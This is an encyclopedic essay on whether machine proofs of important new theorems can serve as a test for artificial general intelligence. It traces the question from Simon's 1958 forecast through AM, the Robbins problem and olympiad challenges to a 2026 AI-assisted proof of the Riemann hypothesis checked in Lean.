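# Mathematical research as a test of artificial general intelligence

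## What is being defined, and what mathematical research involves

Mathematical research is one proposed test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. In its simplest form, the test is whether a machine can find and prove an important new theorem. Machines can now do that, at least with people working alongside them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, produced over months of work with the company's model Claude. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called the hypothesis "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", named as such decades in advance.

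The proof did not end the disagreement about whether AGI exists. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, wrote that superintelligence might be close, or that AI might solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Others had claimed that AGI existed before the proof appeared. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test.

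AGI is hard to define partly because generality and intelligence are different things. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* contrasts a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but not very good at anything. It also reports the view of Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that those early models were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Anyone who requires a high level of ability as well as breadth will put the date later, or in the future. People also disagree about which abilities should count. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term once included physical jobs such as fixing a car, but most of the field dropped these when robotics fell behind.

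In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that people define AGI differently because they want different things from AI. More careful drafting probably won't resolve that disagreement. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts for very little by that standard, since hardly anyone earns a living by proving theorems, but it counts for a good deal to someone who wants a machine scientist.

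### Four roles for a mathematical achievement

Someone who links an achievement in mathematics to AGI could be making any of four distinct claims, and each can be wrong for a different reason.

- A definition by decree fixes what a word will mean: "By AGI I mean a machine that can prove important new theorems."
- A sufficient condition guarantees AGI: "Nothing could prove the Riemann hypothesis unless it could also do everything else that people can do."
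- A necessary condition is something any AGI must be able to do: "A machine that cannot find a new proof without help is not an AGI yet."
- An indicator makes AGI more likely without guaranteeing it: "If a machine proves the Riemann hypothesis, AGI is probably here or close."

A definition made by decree can be useless, or confusingly far from what other people mean, but it can't be false. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares several definitions and then openly chooses to treat AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. A proposed sufficient condition fails if any system meets it and is plainly not general, while a proposed necessary condition fails if something generally intelligent doesn't meet it. The theorem test has an obvious difficulty as a necessary condition, because almost no human has ever proved an important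 new theorem.

Indicators come in degrees, and Bayes' rule gives the degree exactly. Write *G* for "this system is an AGI" and *T* for "this system has proved the theorem". Then

odds of *G* after seeing *T* = odds of *G* before × P(*T* given *G*) / P(*T* given not *G*).

Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that someone gives *G* a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, and thinks an AGI would have a 90% chance of proving the theorem. If a system that is not an AGI would have a 30% chance, the proof triples the odds and raises the probability of *G* to 25%. If such a system would have only a 1% chance, the proof multiplies the odds by 90 and raises the probability above 90%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends mostly on how likely a system without general ability was to find the proof. If that chance is zero, the indicator becomes a sufficient condition.

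Many disagreements about AGI come from confusing these roles. Marcus argues that if AGI had arrived, Alpöge would not have needed to guide the process. He is treating the ability to work without guidance as a necessary condition for AGI, and the proof could still be an indicator even if that condition isn't met. Yudkowsky's canary is an indicator of danger, so it doesn't require Claude to be an AGI already. Both could be right on this point. They do disagree about how far the methods behind the proof will carry over to other fields, which is an empirical question that a definition of AGI can't settle.

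Complaints about moving goalposts often come from the same confusion between necessary and sufficient conditions. If someone says that no machine is an AGI until it can prove new theorems, a listener may take this to mean that proving new theorems would be enough. When a machine proves one and the speaker still doesn't call it an AGI, the listener feels cheated, although the speaker has been consistent. Sometimes the speaker did offer a sufficient condition and then withdrew it. Telling the cases apart requires knowing which kind of condition the speaker had in mind at the start, and people rarely say. ARC Prize, which runs a set of reasoning tests called ARC-AGI-3, is an exception. The AGI Society notes that ARC Prize warns against treating even a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

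### What mathematicians do

Mathematical research involves asking questions and making conjectures as well as proving theorems, as a very old example shows. A prime is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 or 11. There are 25 primes below 100, 168 below 1,000 and 1,229 below 10,000, so they become rarer as numbers get larger. Asking whether they ever stop is already mathematics. Someone who looks at the counts and guesses that the primes go on forever has made a conjecture, a statement that people believe but nobody has yet proved.

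Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite list of primes. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives a new number. Every whole number above 1 has a prime factor, so the new number has one too. That factor cannot be on the list, because dividing the new number by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. So no finite list contains every prime. For example, the list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 gives 30,031, which is 59 × 509, and neither factor is on the list.

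Somebody then has to check the argument. A careful reader will notice that it relies on every whole number above 1 having a prime factor, which needs its own proof. Somebody also has to explain the argument, for instance by warning students that the new number need not be prime (30,031 is not).

The definition took work as well. Why leave out 1, which only 1 and itself divide? If 1 were a prime, 6 would be 2 × 3 and also 1 × 2 × 3 and 1 × 1 × 2 × 3, and it would no longer be true that each number breaks into primes in exactly one way. Leonhard Euler needed that fact in 1737 for a second proof. For each prime *p*, Euler expanded a fraction into an endless sum:

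1/(1 − 1/*p*) = 1 + 1/*p* + 1/*p*² + 1/*p*³ + …

Multiplying these sums together over all the primes gives each of the terms 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on exactly once, because each whole number breaks into primes in exactly one way. Those terms add up to more than any finite number. But if there were only finitely many primes, the product would be finite, which is a contradiction.

Euclid had proved Euler's theorem about two thousand years earlier. Euler's new contribution was the link between primes and calculus, which the exposition *The Infinitude of the Primes* suggests could be treated as the start of analytic number theory. The Riemann hypothesis belongs to that field. Replacing each 1/*n* in Euler's sum with 1/*n*ˢ, letting *s* be a complex number, and extending the result to values of *s* where the sum itself makes no sense gives the Riemann zeta function. Bernhard Riemann conjectured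 in 1859 that, apart from a well-understood set, every *s* at which this function equals zero has real part 1/2. Knowing where the zeros lie lets mathematicians determine how closely they can estimate the number of primes up to a given size.

So a theorem can matter less than the work that led to it, which is much harder to score. *First Proof* (2026), an experiment in which mathematicians set AI systems research questions whose answers they had not published, divides research into choosing questions, developing theories (including new definitions), and finding and proving answers. It tests only the last because that is the easiest to measure. In its successor, *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) rate the search for good conjectures and definitions as at least as important as proving, but acknowledge that they have no concrete proposal for measuring it.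 Concept formation here means inventing new definitions, questions or theories, as opposed to answering questions already posed. Alpöge and Claude answered a question that Riemann had posed, so their achievement did not include inventing the question, though their proof may contain new concepts.

There is also work to do after the proof. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, describes five stages: someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, someone writes it up so that others can follow it, the community digests and accepts it, and it eventually enters the textbooks, often in a better form than the original. Tao considers the last stage, which Euclid's argument reached long ago, the slowest and most valuable.

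### Formal proof and Lean

An open problem is a precisely stated mathematical question that nobody has answered. The Riemann hypothesis was open until November 2026. P versus NP asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. It was still open on 25 November, when Mowshowitz reported betting markets on when somebody would resolve it.

Mathematicians normally write proofs in ordinary language and symbols, and leave out what they expect readers to fill in. A formal proof leaves out nothing and is written in a language that lets a computer check every step against the rules of logic. The language mathematicians use most for formal proofs is Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has nearly 300,000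 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors. A new proof can use any of these theorems and definitions.

The infinitude of primes is in the library. The statement, as it appears in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite*, is one line:

`theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) : ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p`

The statement means that for every natural number *n* there is a prime *p* that is at least *n*. The proof is a variant of Euclid's. Multiply all the numbers from 1 to *n*, add 1, and let *p* be the smallest factor of the result greater than 1. Such a factor has to be prime. If *p* were no bigger than *n*, it would divide the product, and so also the 1 that is left over, which is impossible. In Lean, each of these steps cites an earlier theorem by name, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the whole proof.

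The word "infinite" occurs only in the theorem's name, not in its statement. A person has to see that "there is always a prime at least this big" is the same claim as "there are infinitely many primes". ZIB's *Infinitude of Primes* (2024), a tutorial page from a research institute in Berlin, proves five such versions equivalent. The translation is easy for primes, but it can go wrong even for a famous theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem says that no *positive* whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept the faulty statement, because a theorem can be stated in Lean without being proved.

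For this reason "Lean checked it" covers several separate checks: that the formal statement matches the theorem people care about, that the code compiles, that it proves that statement and not a close relative, and that independent checking programs accept the proof. The last check guards against bugs in the kernel, which became a greater worry in 2026 when AI models became very good at finding them, as Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's 17-million-line proof passed all four checks within about a day, helped by the fact that experts had already vetted the statement as part of Mathlib. The recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a vast theorem about symmetry, is in a weaker position because its statement rests on about 5,600 lines of AI-written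 definitions, and Xena mentions no one who claims to have carefully checked the hardest of them.

Writing formal proofs by hand is very slow. Formalizing the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor, according to Hales. In autoformalization, an AI reads an ordinary paper and writes the formal proof. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with a proof of 13 million lines.

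### Language models and training by reward

Claude and GPT-6 Astra are language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it a word or part of a word at a time, using a calculation with a huge number of adjustable values. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a large body of writing. At each word, the training procedure adjusts the values to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. Predicting well requires more than grammar. For example, correctly continuing "the smallest prime factor of 30,031 is" requires some arithmetic.

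Developers then add training by reward, or reinforcement learning. They give the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, and the model makes many attempts, writing out its reasoning each time. A checking program scores every attempt, say 1 for the answer 59 and 0 for anything else. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that text like that in the high-scoring attempts becomes more likely, and repeats this over a great many problems. Nobody has to supply a worked solution. One weakness is that a lucky guess, or bad reasoning that happens to end at 59, earns the same reward as a sound argument. Lean removes most of that weakness for proofs because it checks every step as well as the conclusion.

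A checkable domain is a field in which a computer can check answers reliably and with little computation. Much of mathematics qualifies, including questions such as whether 59 divides 30,031. But no program can score some mathematical decisions, such as the decision to exclude 1 from the primes.

People often test more than a single model. Abouzaid and colleagues use the word "harness" for code that calls a model, perhaps many times, and has it check and revise its own work. A company may also divide a job between models. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from an unreleased model, and GPT-6 Astra then helped to formalize it. The AGI Society notes, for anyone judging Astra, that one system can't necessarily do what several can do together.

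## The first criterion: an important new theorem found by a machine

People were using machines to look for theorems long before language models existed. In 1956 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in logic. They tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to Swarthmore's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter. All 52 were already known, but one of the program's proofs was more elegant than the one in the book.

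*Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, by the computer scientist Colton, quotes what Russell wrote to Simon about the Logic Theorist's proof of theorem 2.85. Russell was delighted and ready to believe that machines could do all of deductive logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote an article about the proof and listed the Logic Theorist as a co-author. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it because one of the authors was a program.

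The Logic Theorist relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a solution but don't guarantee one. A program that tried every possible sequence of logical steps in order would eventually find any proof that exists, but the number of sequences multiplies with each extra step, so in practice it would find only short proofs.

### The forecast of 1958

Simon expected heuristics to work far outside logic. In a 1957 speech, published with Newell the next year, he made four predictions for the following ten years, which the blog Conversable Economist reprints. He predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs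 or of qualitative statements.

Simon also made a much broader claim in the speech, that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that in a "visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. That is close to what people now mean by AGI. His audience worked in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organizations, and his argument started from the limits of that field. It could deal with problems that were stated in numbers and could be solved by a known procedure. Most executive decisions aren't like that. Someone drafting a sick-leave policy, for example, has to find words, not numbers. Simon argued that a program that finds proofs by heuristics is already doing the "creative" and "intuitive" part of a scientist's work, so intuition no longer belonged only to humans.

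Simon credited machines with thought before any machine had found a new theorem, and he listed such a theorem as one of four things to expect along the way. It was meant at most to indicate the breadth he foresaw, not to prove it. Other people later turned it into a criterion by asking whether a machine had met it.

The criterion is loosely worded. It is usually easy to establish whether a theorem is new. The meaning of "discover" is less clear, because it can mean finding a proof or thinking of the statement to be proved. Simon used it in the first sense when he described the Logic Theorist, which could "discover proofs", but in that sense "discover and prove" is redundant. Simon gave no standard for "important".

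The closest thing to a success within the ten years came in 1966. Beeson recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that someone was guiding an interactive program called SAM toward a proof of a known theorem and noticed that an equation the program had derived led directly to the answer to an open question. SAM had no way to distinguish that equation from the rest of its output, so a person had to recognize its importance.

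### The four-color theorem

Ten years later a computer helped to prove the famous four-color theorem, which states that four colors are enough to color any map in the plane so that countries sharing a border have different colors. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw.

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken found a valid proof of the four-color theorem. They showed that if any map needed a fifth color, the smallest such map would have to contain at least one arrangement of countries from a finite list. For each arrangement, a computer then checked that a four-coloring of a smaller map would always yield a four-coloring of the map containing the arrangement. The smallest map needing five colors therefore cannot exist, so no map needs five colors. Beeson puts the number of cases at 1,476, and Colton puts the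 computing time at about 1,200 hours.

No human could check those cases by hand, and mathematicians argued about whether the result was a proof. The journal's editors had someone write a second, independent program to check the first. Some mathematicians were still unhappy much later. *The Death of Proof* (Horgan, 1993) quotes Pierre Deligne, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as saying, "I believe in a proof if I understand it, if it's clear." Colton reports that most mathematicians now accept the theorem, partly because Robertson and colleagues published a simpler proof in 1996, though it also needs a computer.

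The 1976 proof of the four color theorem would have fulfilled Simon's forecast, about a decade late, if importance were the only requirement. Beeson rules it out because of how much of the result came from people. The conjecture was more than a century old, and Appel and Haken supplied the strategy and reduced the problem to a list of cases, which the computer worked through.

### AM, a program that proposed concepts

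In the same year Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, described AM, a program with nearly the opposite abilities. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) starts from the observation that scientists usually find it easier to work on a given problem than to come up with a new one that is both interesting and manageable. The program was an early attempt to mechanize concept formation. It was designed to propose concepts and conjectures, and it could not prove anything.

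Lenat started AM with 115 concepts, most of them from the elementary theory of finite sets, such as equality, union and deletion. They did not include numbers. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots for things such as its definition, examples, generalizations and related conjectures, and most slots started out blank. One slot held a number called Worth, which scored how interesting the concept was. Lenat also wrote 242 heuristics for filling in the slots.

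Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, explains how the program ran. AM kept a list of tasks, such as "fill in examples of primes". Attached to each task were reasons for doing it, and the reasons determined a priority score. AM then repeated the following steps:

1. Take the task with the highest score.
2. Collect the heuristics that bear on it.
3. Run them. A heuristic can fill in a slot, create a new concept, or add a task to the list along with a reason for it.
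4. Go back to the list.

If several heuristics proposed the same task for different reasons, its score went up. Tasks similar to the one just finished got a bonus, which kept the program from jumping between topics. AM also gave tasks with better reasons more time and memory before abandoning them.

A few such rules led AM from sets to prime numbers. One heuristic was to generalize any concept with very few examples. When AM tested pairs of sets for equality, hardly any were equal, so it added "generalize equality" to its list of tasks. One of the resulting generalizations was "has the same length as", which provides a basis for counting. AM derived addition from the union of sets. It reached multiplication in four separate ways and, when these turned out to agree, gave multiplication a high Worth.

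Another heuristic was to look at the inverse of any interesting operation. The inverse of multiplication is splitting a number into factors. A further heuristic was to look at the inputs that give an operation's most extreme values, which here meant the numbers with as few divisors as possible. AM recorded primes as numbers with exactly two divisors, which excludes 1. It went on to conjecture that every number breaks into primes in exactly one way, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture).

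In a couple of hours AM defined about 300 concepts, roughly half of them well known in mathematics. Lenat admits that AM found nothing "new-to-Mankind" on its own, though it inspired some new mathematics. The main example concerned numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite extreme from primes. Lenat studied these numbers after AM proposed them as a topic.

AM's scores for interest are relevant to Simon's forecast because a machine that finds important theorems without help needs some way to tell what is important. The scores worked well near the starting concepts and badly elsewhere. AM defined exponentiation, found no obvious properties and dropped it. It also never mastered remainders or greatest common divisors, which halted its number theory. Lenat argued that people can often judge a concept's value only in hindsight, and that heuristics are mostly compressed hindsight. A program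 exploring new territory has no such hindsight or heuristics to draw on. When Lenat made AM alternate between its top-rated task and a random one, it still ran about half as fast, but its users no longer thought it behaved like a rational researcher.

AM caused a stir. Haase recalls in *Discovery Systems* that it seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep", but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. Horgan reports that skeptics suspected Lenat had in effect built the results into the program. They had a point, because Lenat wrote the heuristics partly by working backward from known discoveries, and his thesis uses primes as an example of how to do this. But the heuristics don't mention primes, and AM was almost as productive when Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from geometry.

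An outsider could not easily settle the matter. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used AM to illustrate a general fault in artificial intelligence research, that people built impressive programs without clearly stating the theory behind them. They found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure" and argued that work of this kind gives other researchers no stable base to build on. If readers can't tell which parts of a program produced a discovery, they also can't tell how much of it to credit to the programmer. Dietterich likewise complained that the field did too little follow-up experimentation, citing AM among other examples.

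Lenat's thesis described AM's limitations, but his later paper on its successor, *EURISKO*, refers to AM's "ultimate failure". *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, by Lenat and Brown, attributes the trouble to AM's inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. A heuristic suited to sets won't necessarily help much with divisors. Letting AM explore heuristics as it had explored numbers had at first looked like a simple remedy. But AM's concepts were small programs in the language Lisp, and much of its strength came from writing and testing such programs. That probably suited elementary mathematics unusually well, since a line or two of code can define a prime, whereas it is much harder to write a short program for "a good way to look for theorems".

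### The Leibniz Prize

In the early 1980s the computer scientist and entrepreneur Edward Fredkin offered a $100,000 award, the Leibniz Prize, for what Simon had predicted. Horgan writes that Fredkin hoped to revive a sagging interest in machine mathematics. Amarel (1984), in *Fredkin Prize for Computer Math Discovery*, passed the announcement on to an online discussion group. According to the announcement, Woody Bledsoe of the University of Texas would lead the committee that wrote the rules. Most of its members were mathematicians, including Paul Halmos and Daniel Gorenstein, but it also included John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence.

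Simon had not said what counts as important or how much of the work the computer has to do, so the prize criteria had to define both. The American Mathematical Society, which took over running the prize in the mid-1980s, sets out the criteria in *Automatic Theorem Proving Prizes*. To win, someone had to prove a "substantial" theorem with a computer doing a major part of the work, and the criteria explained both requirements in some detail.

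The paper had to be a natural candidate for one of the society's established prizes, such as the Cole or the Veblen, or even for a Fields Medal. Publication in a good journal was not enough. The proof also had to be at least as sophisticated as the proofs of certain classical theorems were when they first appeared. These included the fundamental theorem of algebra, which says that every polynomial equation has a solution in the complex numbers, and Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which says that continuously moving the points of a disk within the disk always leaves at least one point where it started.

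The committee conceded that the computer's role was difficult to define precisely, but required it to be more than a "mere auxiliary". It would be enough for the computer to contribute a new technique or an original and meaningful definition, suggest an interesting intermediate result, or see wider applications. The committee also allowed for contributions that nobody could yet foresee.

These rules set a higher standard for the theorem than Simon's forecast did, and a lower one for the machine. The computer did not have to work alone or think of the theorem. A program like AM could have qualified by supplying one good definition, if that definition led somebody to a proof of prize-winning quality. The four-color theorem could have met the standard of quality, but the computer's part was checking cases, which is close to what "mere auxiliary" was meant to exclude.

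The committee left importance largely undefined, relying on a guess about what the judges of other prizes would think. That may be the best anyone can do, since mathematicians decide what matters in mathematics. But it gave programmers no definite goal, and it meant that the success of a claim would depend on the judges' taste.

In 1993 two people thought they might be close to winning. Larry Wos of Argonne National Laboratory had a program that had solved problems in mathematics and logic that had "stumped people for years". Siemion Fajtlowicz of the University of Houston had written Graffiti, a program that proposed thousands of conjectures in graph theory, the study of networks. According to Horgan's article, the test required a theorem with a "profound effect" on mathematics. Horgan asked one of the judges, the Fields medalist David Mumford, when somebody might pass it. "Not now, not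 100 years from now," Mumford said. In November 2026, Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude had helped produce.

By then the Leibniz Prize was no longer on offer. The AMS lists several winners of two companion awards, given to people for foundational or promising research on automatic theorem proving, but no winner of the prize itself. The funders have withdrawn their support, and the society has no plans for further awards.

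Fredkin's foundation had a similar prize for chess, and that one worked. The Chessprogramming Wiki lists $5,000 for the first program to reach master level, $10,000 for the first at international master level, and $100,000 in 1997 for the team behind IBM's Deep Blue, the first machine to beat a reigning world champion. Chess has rules that determine who has won and ratings that measure progress, so nobody had to decide whether Deep Blue's win was profound. Mathematics has no comparable rules or ratings for the importance of a theorem.

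### The Robbins problem

In 1996 a computer solved an open problem that had resisted people for about 60 years. It concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". The mathematician Herbert Robbins had written down three equations, in which + can stand for "or" and *n* for "not". The first says that the order of the terms in a sum makes no difference, and the second says the same about their grouping. The third is less familiar:

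*n*(*n*(*x* + *y*) + *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*))) = *x*

It is also true in ordinary logic. *n*(*x* + *y*) means that *x* and *y* are both false, and *n*(*x* + *n*(*y*)) means that *x* is false and *y* is true. At least one of these holds exactly when *x* is false, and the outermost *n* turns "*x* is false" back into *x*.

Robbins conjectured the converse, that these three equations are enough to yield every law of Boolean algebra. This is much harder, because a proof may use nothing except the three equations. It can't even assume that two "nots" cancel. Earlier work had shown that it would be enough to derive one more equation, due to Edward Huntington:

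*n*(*n*(*x*) + *y*) + *n*(*n*(*x*) + *n*(*y*)) = *x*

It looks like a small rearrangement of Robbins's third equation, but nobody managed to derive one from the other. Beeson notes that Alfred Tarski, one of the leading logicians of the century, was among those who tried.

EQP, a program written by William McCune at Argonne, found the proof. It derived new equations from the ones it already had until it reached its target, without interpreting the symbols. The search took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory. The program was running in the background, and nobody noticed for a day that it had finished. The proof was only 15 lines long, so people could check it themselves, which avoided a long argument like the one over the four-color theorem.

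People also contributed to the result. Robbins had posed the question, and Steve Winker, following advice from Wos, had combined computer searches with ordinary mathematics to find two simpler conditions, either of which would settle it. EQP proved the second. Colton considers this preparation essential. A general-purpose prover solved the problem, but only after people and other programs had built a good deal of theory. EQP's role still differed from the computer's role in the four-color theorem, because McCune had a statement to prove but no proof of any sort, while Appel and Haken already had a strategy for a proof and needed to know whether the cases would check out.

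A front-page story in *The New York Times* on 10 December 1996 reported a major proof that "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". A few people wondered whether mathematicians had tried their hardest on the problem. Beeson says these discussions were usually short because none of the critics could find a proof either.

### Two verdicts on the forecast

Beeson and Colton agreed about what EQP had done. Beeson thought Simon's prediction came true on the day of that front page, after forty years instead of ten. But Colton concluded that, as of 2002, no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians would call important.

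Part of the difference is in how they report the forecast. In Beeson's version, Simon predicted that computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which leaves out the words "discover" and "important". EQP did prove a new theorem, but other programs had done so before it. In the early 1990s, researchers at Argonne generated equations exhaustively and used a prover called Otter to test whether any of them was equivalent to all the usual laws of a group, the basic structure in the algebra of symmetry. Some were, so one equation could replace the whole set. If any new theorem counts, Simon's prediction came true at least a few years before December 1996. Beeson presumably chose the Robbins problem because it was well known and hard, and so restored something like the requirement that the theorem be important.

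Colton judges discovery and importance separately. The single equations for groups count as discoveries because the computer both found and proved them. So do some theorems in geometry and some results about quasigroups, which are multiplication tables in which each element appears once in every row and column. Colton doubts that mathematicians would call any of these important. Colton does call the Robbins theorem important, but says that EQP proved it without discovering it. Graffiti's conjectures interested many graph theorists, who published more than 60 papers about them, but the program could not prove any of them.

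So the dispute depends largely on the word "important". Without it, Colton would have to agree that the forecast had come true, because by 2002 computers had discovered and proved plenty of new theorems. The meaning of "discover" also matters for the Robbins theorem. If it only means finding a proof, then on Colton's own account a computer had discovered and proved an important theorem by 1996. If it also means thinking of the statement, EQP fails, and so does Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, since Riemann posed the question. The looser reading fits Simon's description of the Logic Theorist better, but then the outcome depends on whether the Robbins theorem was important enough, and by what standard. Colton considered it important and it made a front page, but it was probably not a natural candidate for a Fields Medal, which is roughly what the Leibniz Prize required.

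Colton tries to define importance. A result may be useful within its own field, imply many other results, or connect areas that seemed unrelated. Sometimes the theorem matters less than an idea in its proof. In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois showed that no formula of a certain kind solves every polynomial equation, but the concept of a group, which he introduced in the process, turned out to be more valuable. These qualities are hard to see at the time, and Colton allows that some of the computer results of 2002 might look important one day.

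Simon told Colton that there had been so little progress on the harder version of the task because the field had largely given up heuristics in favor of complete methods, which are sure to find a proof eventually but require impractically large searches. Colton thought this a little unfair and pointed to mathematicians' lack of interest. Even Ranganathan Padmanabhan, who had used Otter to prove many new results, never ran the program personally but sent the problems to McCune and got proofs back by email. Above all, researchers had put much more work into proving theorems than into forming concepts and making conjectures, so computers were better at solving problems than at coming up with good ones.

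Even if Beeson is right about the forecast, Simon's broader claim about machines doesn't follow. EQP worked on equations and could not have done unrelated work such as drafting a workplace policy. Proving a theorem like Robbins's can't be sufficient for AGI, because EQP did that in 1996 and nobody, including Beeson, thinks AGI arrived then. When Beeson wrote, computers had found the first proofs of fewer than 100 theorems. Beeson compared the way they did mathematics to the way submarines swim, with more power than a fish but less grace, and thought that a long computer proof answering a famous open question was "not imminent".

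## What later versions ask a machine to do

Simon never defined "important" or "discovery", so Beeson and Colton could disagree about whether his forecast had come true. Some later proposals avoid this problem by replacing the important theorem with a task that a computer or a panel of judges can mark. Others require more than a theorem, such as a new concept or a new physical theory, even though these are harder to mark. Only a few of these proposals say that success would amount to AGI.

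### Contest problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest in which school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. In September 2019 Daniel Selsam of Microsoft Research and others announced the IMO Grand Challenge, which was to "build an AI that can win a gold medal in the competition". Selsam told Quanta Magazine the following year that the contest represents "the hardest class of problems that smart people can be taught to solve" with some reliability. The magazine wrote that a machine that excelled at it would have matched "an important dimension of human cognition", which makes a gold medal at most an indicator of AGI.

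To avoid arguments about marking, the organizers proposed giving the machine each problem as a formal statement in Lean. It would have to return a formal proof that Lean's kernel could check within 10 minutes. Unlike human contestants, it could not earn partial credit.

These rules describe a narrower feat than winning a gold medal, because a contestant has to read the question and the rules let a person do that for the machine. Skuse's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that in 2024 people translated the problems by hand before two Google systems solved four of the six. The rules also excluded machines that answer in English. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2021), Jason Rute decided that the main question was whether a computer could get a gold medal, and what that would take.

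The difference mattered in July 2025, when experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 with proofs in ordinary language. They met the challenge as Rute understood it but not as the organizers had written it. OpenAI's announcement, reprinted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, said its model had achieved "a longstanding grand challenge in AI". A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025) remarked that it had turned out to be a weak assumption that a formal system would achieve this.

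The AIMO Prize, launched in 2023, requires models to take in problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read. Experts grade these solutions by the usual olympiad criteria, with the drawback that success depends on human judges. The organizers suggest that the prize could be "a new Turing Test", and point out that IMO gold medalists are 50 times more likely than a typical Cambridge PhD graduate to win a Fields Medal. But that figure describes people, and a program that has practiced on a huge number of contest problems might do well at the olympiad without having whatever makes gold medalists good at research.

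Contest problems call for some ingenuity. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2019) noted that many olympiad proofs of inequalities are "very short and ingenious", and reported Selsam's hunch that machine learning would be able to find them. But students can train for this kind of ingenuity, and whoever sets a problem already knows a solution.

In its announcement, OpenAI also compared the IMO with easier sets of problems by how long the best humans need per problem. They take about 0.1 minutes on one set of school word problems, 1 minute and 10 minutes on two harder sets, and 100 minutes on the IMO. By this measure, a gold medal is a step toward research, and there is no particular reason to equate it with AGI. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on the model, told Scientific American that OpenAI's goal was to build AGI and not necessarily to win competitions.

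### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody has a solution to an open problem, so a machine can't have memorized one. In *Notes on a Path to AI Assistance in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich looked for an end goal to work backwards from and began with the "Holy Grail" of "AI solves the Riemann hypothesis", though any other major, longstanding problem would do as well. Kontorovich wanted AI that is useful to research mathematicians and was not proposing a criterion for AGI, but saw a loophole that would affect either use. The machine might produce a million lines of dense, incomprehensible proof. The Lean proof that Alpöge released in 2026 has 17 million lines.

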